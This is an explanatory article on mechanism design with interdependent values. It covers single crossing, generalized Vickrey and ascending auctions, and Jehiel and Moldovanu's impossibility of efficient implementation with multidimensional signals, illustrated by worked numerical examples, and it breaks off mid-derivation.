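# Interdependent values and the Jehiel–Moldovanu impossibility of efficient implementation

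## What are interdependent values, and why do they break the usual mechanism?

Values are interdependent when one party's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another. For example, an oil company with its own geological survey of a tract of land knows something about what the drilling rights are worth to every rival. Interdependent values are studied in mechanism design, the branch of economics that examines which rules (of an auction, a vote or a contract) lead people with private information to good collective outcomes. The economists Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved the central negative result on the topic in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001). It applies when each party's information has more than one dimension and is independent of the other parties' information. For almost all ways in which values can depend on such information, no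 set of rules can both induce honest reports and pick the outcome with the highest total value.

The simplest case has no interdependence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) illustrates it with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. How much you would enjoy the evening depends on your own taste, so learning that someone else would pay twice as much would not change what it is worth to you. Economists call this a private value. A raw diamond on sale to dealers is the opposite extreme. All of them will cut it and resell the stones, so it is worth about the same to whoever buys it, but each dealer has only an estimate of that sum and would revise it on seeing the others' estimates. Economists call this a common value.

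The value of land over a possible oil field is usually part common and part private. The quantity of oil matters to every bidder, while the cost of extracting it depends on each bidder's own equipment. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, point out that if even one bidder runs a private geological test, the sale no longer has private values. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020), independent private values are rare in practice, since the assumption does not suit any object whose resale value is important.

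Dasgupta and Maskin use "common values" for every case in which one buyer's value depends on another's information. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) reserves the phrase for the diamond case and calls the wider class interdependent. The narrow usage is safer because a pure common value makes efficiency trivial. If the diamond is worth the same to every dealer, the outcome is efficient whichever dealer wins.

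### Signals, mechanisms and honest reports

An agent is any party to the decision, and its signal is whatever it privately knows that bears on the decision. The signal is one-dimensional if it is a single number, such as an estimate of the oil in the ground, and multidimensional if it is a list of numbers, such as that estimate together with the firm's drilling cost and its forecast of the oil price. The decision is a choice among outcomes, such as which firm gets the rights. Each agent attaches a value, in money, to every outcome, and its utility is that value plus any money it receives or minus any money it pays. Payments only move utility from one agent to another, so the efficient outcome is the one that maximises the sum of the agents' values, given everyone's signals.

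A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' messages into an outcome and payments. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined it in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of them. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids. In a direct mechanism, they are reports of the agents' signals.

The revelation principle states that any outcome agents reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also be reached by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. So to show that no mechanism can reach a goal, it is enough to show that no truthful direct mechanism can. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's popular account of the field, traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and credits several researchers, including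 Roger Myerson, with extending it to games in which players are unsure of one another's information.

"Truthful" comes in different strengths:

- Truth-telling is a *dominant strategy* if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others report, honest or not.
- A mechanism is *ex post incentive compatible* if truth-telling is each agent's best choice for every realisation of the others' signals, provided the others are truthful. An agent who learned everyone's signals afterwards would not regret its honesty.
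- A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truth-telling is best on average over the others' signals, again provided the others are truthful. This is the weakest demand, and it leans on the agents' beliefs about how likely the various signals are.

Under private values, dominant-strategy and ex post incentive compatibility coincide. Bidder 2's signal affects bidder 1 only through bidder 2's report, so if bidder 2 lies, bidder 1 is in the same position as if bidder 2 had a different signal and reported it honestly. With interdependent values, bidder 2's true signal also affects bidder 1's value directly, so this argument fails.

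### Why truth pays under private values

William Vickrey's second-price auction of 1961 is the basic case. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Maskin's *Auctions and Efficiency* gives the standard argument for bidding exactly what the object is worth to you. Bidding less does not reduce the price you pay if you win; it only makes winning less likely. Bidding more only adds wins in which somebody else has bid more than your value, so you overpay. Everyone therefore bids their value, and the object goes to the bidder who values it most.

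Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to collective choices in general, producing the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose two housemates, Ann and Ben, can have either a new fridge or a new sofa. Ann values the fridge at 30 and the sofa at 50, while Ben values them at 60 and 20. The fridge wins by 90 to 70. Without Ben, Ann would have had the sofa, so his presence lowers her value by 20, and he pays 20. Ann pays nothing, because Ben would have had the fridge anyway. Ben's net gain is 40. If he claims to value the fridge at only 35 to avoid paying, the sofa wins by 70 to 65, and he pays nothing but gets only 20 from the sofa.

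The general argument takes a few lines. Agent i's payment is the best total the others could have had without i, minus the total they get from the chosen outcome. Agent i's utility is therefore

*i's own value for the outcome + the others' reported values for it − the best the others could have had without i.*

Agent i's report cannot affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total that the mechanism maximises, except that the mechanism uses i's reported value and i cares about its real one. When i reports honestly, the two values are the same, so i cannot do better by misreporting.

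This reasoning holds for signals of any dimension and any distribution, as Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998) stress in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, the working paper behind their theorem. Ben's signal was a pair of numbers, but it could have been a hundred numbers. The reasoning also holds when agents care who else gets what, as Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) explain in their survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*. It does, however, require private values.

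### Where the argument fails

Under interdependence, bidders cannot follow the advice to bid their value. As Motty Perry and Philip Reny point out in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, bidders do not know their own values or anyone else's, because those values depend partly on other people's private information.

Maskin has an example in which this sends the object to the wrong buyer. Three buyers have signals s₁, s₂ and s₃, and their values are

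v₁ = s₁ + ⅔·s₂ + ⅓·s₃
v₂ = s₂ + ⅓·s₁ + ⅔·s₃
v₃ = s₃

Let s₁ and s₂ both equal 1. If s₃ is 0.7, the values of buyers 1 and 2 are 1.9 and 1.8, so buyer 1 should win. If s₃ is 1.3, their values are 2.1 and 2.2, so buyer 2 should win. Only buyer 3 knows s₃, so buyers 1 and 2 submit the same sealed bids in both cases, and a second-price auction gives the object to the wrong buyer in at least one of them.

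The obvious response is to ask for signals instead of bids and let the auctioneer do the arithmetic. Take two bidders with

v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + 0.5·s₁,

and let the signals be 10 and 8. The values are then 14 and 13, so bidder 1 should win. Following the VCG recipe, the auctioneer charges the winner the value that the rival would have had, computed from the reports. Suppose bidder 2 is honest. Bidder 1's gain, given that the object is really worth 14 to it, depends on its own report like this:

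| Bidder 1 reports | Computed v₁ | Computed v₂ | Winner | Price | Bidder 1's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 14 | 13 | Bidder 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 9 | 13 | 12.5 | Bidder 1 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | Tie | 12 | 2, if it wins the tie |
| 7 | 11 | 11.5 | Bidder 2 | none | 0 |

A report slightly above 8 wins outright at a price of almost exactly 12, and the gain is nearly double that from honest reporting. The fourth column of numbers shows why. Bidder 2's value depends partly on bidder 1's signal, so by underreporting that signal, bidder 1 makes the object look less valuable to its rival and lowers its own price. In the housemates' case, Ben could not influence the corresponding term.

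Bidder 1 can gain by shading its report even without knowing that the rival's signal is 8. Suppose it shades by a small amount d. Whenever it still wins, it saves 0.5·d. It gives up the object only when the rival's signal lies within d of its own, and in those cases an honest win would have earned it less than 0.5·d. As long as the rival's signal is spread smoothly over a range, the expected saving is proportional to d and the expected loss to d², so a little shading always raises bidder 1's expected profit, and honest reporting is not even a Bayesian equilibrium.

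With two bidders as alike as these, both may shade their bids in the same way, and the one who values the item more may still win, but only by luck. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a country house. Bob would tear it down and rebuild, so it is worth 10 to him in any condition. Alice would live in it as it stands, so it is worth 100 to her if the condition is good and 1 if it is bad. Only Bob knows the condition. If it is good and Bob says so, Alice gets the house for 10 and he gets nothing. If he reports that it is bad, he wins the house for 1, even though it is worth far more to Alice.

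A different price rule, derived in the next section, restores ex post incentive compatibility in the example with signals 10 and 8, but no price rule makes truth-telling a dominant strategy again. Suppose bidder 2, whose signal is 8, claims 9.8. The computed values are then 14.9 for bidder 1 and 14.8 for bidder 2, so an honest bidder 1 wins and pays 14.8, or 14.7 under the new rule, for something worth 14 to it. Bidder 1 would have done better to report a lower signal and lose. An efficient mechanism has to act on bidder 2's report, but bidder 1's value depends on bidder 2's true signal, so honesty can lose bidder 1 money when the two differ. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit Williams and Radner with showing in 1988 that efficient mechanisms in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy do not, in general, exist in this setting. Eden and colleagues accordingly treat the ex post standard as the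 strongest one available.

Under this weaker standard, truth-telling is an equilibrium, so it is best only if the others are truthful too, and the mechanism may have other equilibria. Chung and Ely (2019) observe that the literature has extended VCG to interdependent values without showing that the extensions are as robust as the original mechanism is with private values.

### From oil leases to a general question

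The model grew out of the study of auctions for mineral rights. In papers of 1969 and 1977, Robert Wilson analysed bidders who differ only in their information about an item that is worth the same to all of them. Wilson had seen oil companies at work from the inside, and told Stanford News' *The bid picture* that "I had no idea how bad their information was". Wilson's model captured the main danger of such auctions, which is that the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, but it left no room for differences in taste or cost.

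Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, asked what a seller must assume to treat the bidders for a painting as having independent private values. The seller must assume that there is no uncertainty about the painting's resale price or authenticity, and that its prestige doesn't depend on other people's admiration. Few paintings meet these conditions. Milgrom and Weber's general model lets each bidder's value depend on everyone's signals, and includes both Vickrey's case and Wilson's. They mainly wanted to know which auction format brings the seller the most money. Efficiency was not much of a problem for them because, as Dasgupta and Maskin note, papers of this kind almost always assumed that bidders' signals follow a symmetric distribution. Under symmetry, the standard auctions already give the object to the bidder who values it most.

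In 1992, Eric Maskin dropped the symmetry assumption and showed that the ordinary ascending auction is often efficient for a single object and one-dimensional signals. He also noted in the same paper that no efficient auction exists if a buyer's value depends on a multidimensional signal, such as one with a private part and a part that matters to everyone.

Jehiel and Moldovanu asked how generally that warning applies. They replaced the single object with any finite set of outcomes and let agents care about who else receives what. For example, a patent holder can license an innovation to some of the firms in an industry. Each licensed firm will have new fixed and marginal costs that only it knows but that affect its rivals' profits. Because the two kinds of cost affect competition differently, no single number can represent both, so signals here are naturally multidimensional. They asked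 whether any mechanism can select the efficient outcome if honest reports need only be optimal in the Bayesian sense. They did not require payments to balance or participation to be voluntary, so even a mechanism that needed an unlimited outside subsidy would have counted as a success.

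## When does an efficient auction exist if each bidder's information is a single number?

An efficient auction exists, roughly speaking, when each bidder's signal matters more to its own value than to any rival's. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. If vᵢ is bidder i's value and sᵢ is its signal, Eden and colleagues write the condition as

∂vᵢ/∂sᵢ ≥ ∂vⱼ/∂sᵢ for every rival j.

The left side is the rate at which i's signal raises i's own value, and the right side is the rate at which it raises j's. Dasgupta and Maskin use a strict inequality, but they need it only at signals where i and j tie for the highest value, because a small change in sᵢ can change who should win only at those signals. The two-bidder example from the last section, with v₁ = s₁ + 0.5·s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + 0.5·s₁, meets the condition everywhere, because a one-unit increase in either signal adds 1 to its owner's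 value and 0.5 to the rival's.

The single-crossing condition takes its name from a graph of the values of i and a rival against sᵢ, with everyone else's signals held fixed. Wherever the two lines meet, i's is steeper, so it can cross the rival's only once, and from below. Bidder i is therefore the efficient winner when sᵢ is above some threshold, and someone else is when it is below.

Private values satisfy the condition because the right side is then zero. Dasgupta and Maskin also describe a case in which each bidder's value is the sum of a common component and a personal one, and each bidder gets a noisy estimate of their own value. A high estimate suggests that both components are high, but only the common one is part of a rival's value, so the estimate raises the bidder's own expected value more.

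### A price the winner cannot influence

Under single crossing, a change to the price rule repairs the Vickrey auction. The generalized Vickrey auction, which grew out of Maskin's 1992 paper, works like this when the auctioneer knows how values depend on signals:

1. Each bidder reports its signal.
2. The auctioneer computes everyone's value from the reports and gives the object to the bidder with the highest.
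3. Keeping the other reports fixed, the auctioneer finds the lowest signal with which the winner would still have won.
4. The winner pays its own value computed at that threshold signal. Losers pay nothing.

In the example with signals 10 and 8, bidder 1 would still win with any signal above 8. If its signal were 8, both values would be 12, so it pays 12 whether it reports 8.5, 10 or 15, and keeps 14 − 12 = 2. Shading its report, which was profitable under the VCG recipe, no longer helps. Bidder 2 cannot profit from exaggerating either. To win, it would have to report more than 10 and pay 15, which is what the object would be worth to it if its signal were 10. The object is actually worth 13 to it.

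If bidder i wins, its gain is its value at its true signal minus its value at the threshold. The threshold depends only on the other bidders' reports, so i's report affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. Since i's value rises with its signal, the gain is positive exactly when its true signal is above the threshold, which is exactly when an honest report wins. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium whatever the distribution of signals.

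### When the wrong party holds the information

In the country house example, the house is worth 100 to Alice in good condition and 1 in bad condition, and only Bob knows which condition it is in. Suppose Bob values it at 11 if it is good and 10 if it is bad, perhaps because he can salvage some of the materials. An efficient auction would give Bob the house only when it is bad.

Let w be how much more Bob pays if he wins than if he loses, counting any reward he gets for losing. If the house is bad, Bob must be willing to win, so w can be at most 10. If it is good, he must be willing to lose, so w must be at least 11. No w satisfies both conditions, so no efficient mechanism exists.

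In the version that Loiseau and colleagues give, Bob's value is always 10. A price of 10 then leaves him indifferent between winning and losing in either condition, so he has no reason to lie and an efficient auction is possible. Their general result is that payments can make an allocation rule truthful if and only if, with the other signals fixed, a bidder's chance of winning never falls when its own value strictly rises. A constant value therefore imposes no constraint. If a sound house were worth less to Bob, say 9 because it costs more to demolish, a price of 9.5 would lead him to buy only if the house were unsound, which is efficient. But if a sound house is worth even slightly more to Bob, as it is worth far more to Alice, efficiency is impossible.

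Dasgupta and Maskin make the same point with a continuous signal. Two wildcatters compete for the right to drill a tract, and oil sells at 4 a unit. Wildcatter 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a unit cost of 2, while wildcatter 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a unit cost of 1. Wildcatter 1 runs a private test and learns that the tract holds s units, so the rights are worth 2s − 1 to wildcatter 1 and 3s − 2 to wildcatter 2. Wildcatter 1 should drill if s is between ½ and 1, and wildcatter 2 should drill if s is above 1.

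So wildcatter 1 has to give up the rights just as they become more valuable to it. If there are 2 units, the rights are worth 3 to wildcatter 1, so it will admit to 2 units only if the auction pays it at least 3 more for that than for claiming 0.8 and winning. But if there are 0.8 units, the rights are worth only 0.6 to it, so it would rather claim 2 and take the money. This assumes that only the winner can check afterwards how much oil there was.

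Whether single crossing holds can depend on which bidder is informed. In a variant from Eden and colleagues, there are no fixed costs and the firm that runs the test also drills at lower cost. Its value is 3s and the other firm's is 2s, so single crossing holds. They also describe two retail chains, one selling ordinary goods and the other luxuries, that bid for a shop after each surveys local incomes. The ordinary chain values the site more than the luxury chain does if incomes are low, and less if they are high, so a finding of high incomes in the ordinary chain's survey is a reason to give the site to its rival.

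Single crossing, which economists often call necessary for efficiency, is necessary only in a qualified sense. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that if the condition fails, then for some distribution of independent signals, no auction is efficient. When signals are correlated, an efficient auction can exist even without single crossing. *On Efficiency of the English Auction* (Birulin and Izmalkov, 2009) also gives examples in which an efficient equilibrium exists although the condition fails.

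### A seller who does not know the valuation functions

An auctioneer who computes values from reported signals must know how each bidder's value depends on everyone's information. Dasgupta and Maskin think this is too much to assume, and they doubt that even the bidders know all of this. A bidder may have no idea what sort of evidence its rival has. Their auction therefore uses contingent bids instead of signals. Each bidder submits a schedule of what it would pay for each value its rival might have.

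Take the signals 10 and 8 again. Bidder 1 knows that if the rival's value is v₂, the rival's signal must be v₂ − 5. Its own value is then 10 + 0.5·(v₂ − 5), so its honest schedule is

b₁(v₂) = 7.5 + 0.5·v₂.

By the same reasoning, bidder 2's honest schedule is b₂(v₁) = 6 + 0.5·v₁. The auctioneer looks for a pair of values that fits both schedules and finds only v₁ = 14 and v₂ = 13. These are the true values, so bidder 1 wins. To set the price, the auctioneer lowers bidder 1's value until it equals the value that bidder 2's schedule gives in response. Solving v = 6 + 0.5·v gives a price of 12, as before. The auctioneer finds the right winner and price without seeing a signal or a valuation function. The rules require each schedule to have a slope between −1 and 1, which ensures that no more than one pair of values fits.

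With two bidders, each schedule has to be right at only one point, the value at which the bidder would tie with its rival. That is 15 for bidder 1 and 12 for bidder 2. If they bid 15 and 12 in an ordinary second-price auction, bidder 1 would win and pay 12. Maskin showed in 1992 that this auction is already efficient for two bidders under single crossing, provided that they bid these break-even values. A bidder who knows nothing about the rival's values can submit the same bid for every contingency and do about as well as in an ordinary second-price auction.

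Contingent bids become essential with three bidders. In Maskin's three-buyer example, buyers 1 and 2 both have a signal of 1, and buyer 3's signal, which they cannot see, determines which of them should win. The honest schedules there are

b₁ = 7/9·s₁ + 2/3·v₂ − 1/9·v₃
b₂ = 7/9·s₂ + 1/3·v₁ + 5/9·v₃
b₃ = s₃

and solving them together recovers the true values. If s₃ is 0.7, buyer 1 wins and pays 1.75 for an object worth 1.9. If s₃ is 1.3, buyer 2 wins and pays 1.9 for an object worth 2.2.

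The auction has two weaknesses. First, the efficient outcome depends on buyer 3's bid, but buyer 3 never wins in these cases, so it neither gains nor loses by bidding honestly. Second, with three or more bidders, more than one set of values may fit the schedules. Dasgupta and Maskin then add a second stage, in which the bidders choose among those sets after seeing one another's schedules.

### Ascending auctions

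An ascending (English) auction reveals buyer 3's information more easily. Buyer 3 knows exactly what the object is worth to it and drops out when the price reaches s₃, which gives the other two the information they need. If buyer 3 leaves at 0.7, buyer 2 then leaves at 1.75 and buyer 1 wins. If buyer 3 leaves at 1.3, buyer 1 then leaves at 1.9 and buyer 2 wins. The winners and prices are the same as with contingent bids, but each buyer only has to decide at each moment whether to stay in.

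Birulin and Izmalkov study the standard model, in which the price rises continuously, everyone sees who leaves, and nobody can come back. In the efficient equilibrium, each bidder infers the signals of those who have left from their exit prices, and leaves when the price reaches what it now believes the object is worth. The auctioneer needs to know only who is still bidding.

Single crossing is enough to make this auction efficient with two bidders, but not with three. Birulin and Izmalkov cite a counterexample by Perry and Reny, with signals between 0 and 1:

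v₁ = s₁ + s₂·s₃
v₂ = ½·s₁ + s₂
v₃ = s₃

Each signal on its own raises its owner's value faster than the other bidders' values. But at signals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, all three values are 0.75. If s₂ and s₃ then rise at the same rate, v₁ grows 1.35 times as fast as v₂ and v₃, so s₁ would have to fall to keep the three values tied as the price rises. Bidder 1 would then have to leave earlier with a higher signal than with a lower one. That cannot happen in an efficient equilibrium, and Perry and Reny prove that no such equilibrium exists.

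Vijay Krishna's *Asymmetric English auctions* (2003) gives two conditions, each of which guarantees that an English auction has an efficient equilibrium for any number of bidders. Both apply when several bidders tie for the highest value and one of their signals rises. Under "average crossing", every other tied bidder's value rises by less than the tied bidders' average. Under "cyclical crossing", the bidders have a fixed circular order, and the increase in value is largest for the bidder whose signal rose and shrinks with each bidder after that.

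Birulin and Izmalkov then found a condition that is essentially necessary and sufficient. If the signals of any group of tied bidders rise slightly, at least one member of that group must be among those with the highest value afterwards. If this holds everywhere, the auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium. If it fails, no efficient equilibrium exists for any distribution of signals, apart from three special cases.

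Some other auction designs are efficient under weaker conditions, but they are more complicated or less secure. For example, Sergei Izmalkov showed in 2003 that this is true of an ascending auction in which bidders can re-enter after dropping out. Re-entry also lets bidders send one another messages, which could help them collude.

According to Jehiel and Moldovanu, Lawrence Ausubel's ascending auction for several identical units is efficient if bidders are symmetric and each values every extra unit equally. Dasgupta and Maskin note that it is not generally efficient outside private values. In *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, Perry and Reny drop both the symmetry and equal-value assumptions. Their auction amounts to a set of single-unit Vickrey auctions between pairs of bidders, spread over two rounds of bidding, so it extends Maskin's result that efficiency is easy to achieve with two bidders.

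### Is the efficient equilibrium the only one?

Dasgupta and Maskin did not rule out dishonest equilibria in their auction, though they were confident that more elaborate rules could remove them. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that the auction has infinitely many inefficient ex post equilibria, even with two bidders and single crossing.

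Their construction also works in the running example, where the efficient strategy in a second-price auction is to bid 1.5 times your signal. Suppose both bidders do this unless their own signal is between 8 and 10. In that range, bidder 1 bids higher, at 10 + 0.5·s₁, and bidder 2 bids lower, at 8 + 0.5·s₂. If the signals are 8.5 and 9.5, the object is worth 13.25 to bidder 1 and 13.75 to bidder 2, yet bidder 1 wins with a bid of 14.25 against 12.75. Bidder 1 pays 12.75, which is less than its value, and bidder 2 would have to pay 14.25 to win, which is more than its value. Neither would want to change its bid, even after learning the other's signal.

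Private-value auctions also have inefficient equilibria, but in these at least one bidder uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Chung and Ely's inefficient equilibria need not involve any such strategy. Chung and Ely therefore ask what remains if bidders discard weakly dominated strategies, then any that become weakly dominated as a result, and so on.

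Suppose signals in the example run from 0 to 20. A bidder's value lies between its own signal and that signal plus 10, so a bidder should bid 15 only if its signal is between 5 and 15. Once everyone knows this, they can infer that a rival who bids 15 has a signal in that range. A bidder should then bid 15 only if its own signal is between 7.5 and 12.5. The next round narrows the range to between 8.75 and 11.25, and further rounds close in on 10, the signal at which 15 is the efficient bid. Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single crossing is always enough for this process to lead to the efficient bids, given a technical restriction on the order in which bidders discard strategies.

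Singling out the efficient equilibrium by elimination is much harder with more bidders. Chung and Ely take n bidders, each with a value equal to *a* times its own signal plus the sum of everyone else's. The generalized Vickrey auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium whenever *a* is at least 1. With three or more bidders, elimination singles out that equilibrium only if *a* is greater than n − 1, so the weight on a bidder's own signal must exceed the total weight on its rivals' signals. Another kind of auction might do better, because the result covers only auctions in which bidders report their signals directly, and the revelation principle, which would extend it to other auctions, fails for elimination.

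### From one object to any decision

Jehiel and Moldovanu extend the positive result to their general setting, with any finite set of outcomes. In their model each agent's value for an outcome is a weighted sum of all the agents' signals. Write aᵢ(k) for the amount by which a unit of i's signal raises i's own value for outcome k, and Aᵢ(k) for the amount by which it raises everybody's total value for k. Their weak congruence condition is that, for every agent i and every two outcomes k and m,

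if aᵢ(k) > aᵢ(m), then Aᵢ(k) > Aᵢ(m).

Ranking the outcomes by how much i's signal adds to i's own payoff must give the same order as ranking them by how much it adds to total welfare. When a single object is for sale and the losers do not care who wins, this is the single-crossing condition again. The house with values 10 and 11 fails it. The house's good condition adds 1 to Bob's payoff if he gets the house and nothing if Alice does, but it adds 1 to total welfare if he gets it and 99 if she does.

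Their Proposition 5.1 states that if weak congruence holds, an efficient mechanism exists in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Agents' signals may be correlated in any way. The payments do not depend on the distribution of signals, and honest reporting is optimal ex post as well as on average.

The proof builds the payments one step at a time. Because the two rankings agree, the efficient outcome can only move up i's ranking as i's reported signal rises. Each time the outcome switches, i's payment rises by the loss the switch causes the other agents, computed at the switching signal. The two outcomes have the same total value at that signal, so i's gain from the switch equals the others' loss and i is indifferent. If i's true signal is higher, i gains more from the switch than it pays, and if it is lower, i gains less. Agent i therefore wants every switch up to its true signal and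 none beyond it, so it does best by reporting honestly.

Dasgupta and Maskin had used the same idea for auctions of several goods, and their numerical example illustrates the steps. Two goods, A and B, are for sale.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 3s₁ + s₂ | 2s₁ | 5s₁ + 2s₂ |
| Buyer 2 | 2s₂ + ½s₁ | 2s₂ + s₁ | 4s₂ + 2s₁ |

If the signals are 3 and 2, it is efficient for buyer 1 to get both goods, which are worth 19 to it. If s₁ were between 1 and 2, buyer 2 should get B, and if s₁ were below 1, buyer 2 should get both. So buyer 1 pays in two steps:

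- For A, it pays what A adds to buyer 2's value when s₁ is 1, which is 10 − 5 = 5.
- For B, it pays what B is worth to buyer 2 when s₁ is 2, which is 6.

The total is 11, and buyer 1's surplus is 8. If buyer 1 understated its signal to win only A, it would pay 5 for an item worth 11, leaving a surplus of 6.

Weak congruence is a set of inequalities, so if some valuations satisfy it, slightly different ones usually will too. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that it holds for an open set of parameter values. When signals have several dimensions, the corresponding condition is an equation, and almost no valuations satisfy it.

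## Why does efficiency fail when information has several dimensions?

An auctioneer can infer a bidder's signal only from the bidder's behaviour. If the signal has several parts, many different signals can give the bidder the same incentives and so lead to the same behaviour. When the efficient outcome differs between such signals, no auction rules can always produce it. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that such a conflict arises for almost all valuations.

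The model is the linear one from the last section, with N agents and K possible outcomes, except that each agent's signal is now a list of numbers. These vary continuously and are independent of the other agents' signals. An agent's value for an outcome is a weighted sum of the numbers in all agents' signals that bear on that outcome, and everyone knows the weights.

Unlike other impossibility results, the theorem assumes neither budget balance nor voluntary participation. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 result on trade between a buyer and a seller assumes that both must be willing to take part and that no outsider subsidises the deal.

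### Different signals, same behaviour

The simplest case goes back to Maskin's 1992 paper. One object is for sale to two bidders. Each has a private part *p*, which matters only to that bidder, and a common part *c*, which matters to both:

v₁ = p₁ + c₁ + c₂
v₂ = p₂ + c₁ + c₂

The common parts add the same amount to both values, so the efficient winner is the bidder with the higher private part *p*. Suppose bidder 2's private part is 3. Then bidder 1 should win if its signal (p₁, c₁) is (4, 2) and lose if it is (2, 4).

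The object is worth 6 + c₂ to bidder 1 whether the signal is (4, 2) or (2, 4). Because signals are independent, bidder 1 also has the same beliefs about c₂ and about what bidder 2 will do. Any given report therefore yields the same expected gain under either signal, so the same reports are optimal for both.

There is one possible loophole. If two reports were equally good for bidder 1, it might choose one when its signal is (4, 2) and the other when it is (2, 4). Dasgupta and Maskin exclude this by assumption, considering only equilibria in which a bidder facing the same decision behaves the same way. Jehiel and Moldovanu do not need the assumption. Let t = p₁ + c₁. A report that wins with probability q gives bidder 1 an expected utility of q·t plus an amount that doesn't depend on t. Plotted against t, each report is a straight line with slope q, and bidder 1's best achievable utility is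 the upper edge of all these lines. Two reports with different chances of winning can both be best only at a kink in that edge, and the kinks together have probability zero. For practically every t, then, all signals with the same total must have the same chance of winning, whereas in an efficient auction the chance would depend on p₁ alone.

Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the problem with two wildcatters who want to drill the same tract. Each privately knows its own drilling cost and has tested a different half of the tract for oil. The rights are worth the total quantity of oil minus the driller's own cost, so the wildcatter with the lower cost should drill. If wildcatter 1's cost and its estimate of the oil in its half rise by the same amount, the rights are worth the same to it and it bids the same, even though it may no longer have the lower cost.

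Governments meet a version of this when they license firms to serve a market. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2003), in *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry*, consider firms that privately know both their fixed cost and their marginal cost. A lower marginal cost benefits consumers, because it lowers the price. A lower fixed cost benefits only the firm. Suppose that demand is such that a monopolist can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q:

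| Marginal cost | Fixed cost | Monopoly profit | Consumers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

If the government could produce the good itself for a total gain of 15, it should license the firm in the first row and turn down the firm in the second. Both would earn 9 from a licence, so both would bid the same for it.

A similar conflict arises when an agent knows something that matters only to others. In the last section, a price of 10 kept Bob honest about the condition of a house that was worth 10 to him either way. This worked only because everyone knew his value was exactly 10. If it could be anything between 5 and 15 and only Bob knew it, no single price would leave him indifferent in every case, so his chance of getting the house could not depend on its condition. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove more generally that no efficient mechanism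 exists if an agent has information about its own value for some outcome and separate information that affects only another agent's value for it, provided that both kinds of information affect which outcome is best.

Efficiency fails even when the dependence on other agents' signals is tiny. Suppose each bidder's value is p + c plus b times the other's common part, where c is the bidder's own common part. The bidder with the higher p + (1 − b)·c should win, but bids depend only on p + c. If b is 0.01, the signals (p, c) = (4, 2) and (2, 4) give scores of 5.98 and 5.96, so a rival with a score of 5.97 should lose to the first and beat the second. But p + c is 6 for both signals, so the bids don't distinguish them. The loss is also tiny, because an auction can always give the object to the bidder with the higher p + c, and when that is the wrong bidder, the loss is less than b times the difference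 between the two common parts.

### One number for each outcome

In Maskin's example, bidder 1 has two relevant numbers, but the mechanism has only one payment to attach to winning. Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem shows that efficiency still fails when each agent has exactly one number for each outcome, even though the mechanism can then attach a separate payment to each number.

The housemates Ann and Ben are again choosing between a fridge and a sofa. Ann has seen both at the shop. Her opinion of how well the fridge works, f, matters equally to both of them. Her opinion of how the sofa suits her back, s, matters only to her. Ben has his own tastes, x for the fridge and y for the sofa.

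| | Fridge | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | f | s |
| Ben's value | f + x | y |
| Total | 2f + x | s + y |

Suppose first that everyone knows Ben's tastes, and that y is 0.1 more than x. Then the fridge is the efficient choice if 2f − s is more than 0.1. If Ann's signal (f, s) is (0.2, 0.4), 2f − s is 0 and they should buy the sofa. If it is (0.4, 0.6), 2f − s is 0.2 and they should buy the fridge.

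Here a mechanism can only attach a payment to each outcome and let Ann choose. With either signal, she prefers the sofa by 0.2. If the bonus for accepting the fridge is less than 0.2, she picks the sofa in both cases, and if it is more than 0.2, she picks the fridge in both. A bonus of exactly 0.2 leaves her indifferent, so she might happen to choose correctly each time. But if her signal were (0.1, 0.2), she would prefer the sofa by only 0.1 and take the fridge with the 0.2 bonus, although the sofa would be better overall.

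On a graph with f on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical axis, the household is indifferent between the two outcomes along a line with a slope of 2, and Ann is indifferent along a line with a slope of 1. Changing the bonus moves Ann's line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so some signals always fall between the two lines and lead to the wrong purchase. If Ann's signal were one-dimensional, the household would be indifferent at a single point, and a suitable bonus could make Ann indifferent at that point too.

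Now suppose that Ben's tastes are private as well, and that x and y are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mechanism has more room to manoeuvre, because Ann's bonus can vary with Ben's report and she cares only about the average. But the chances of the two outcomes add up to one, so her expected utility from any report is

s + (f − s) × (the chance of the fridge) + (an amount that depends only on her report).

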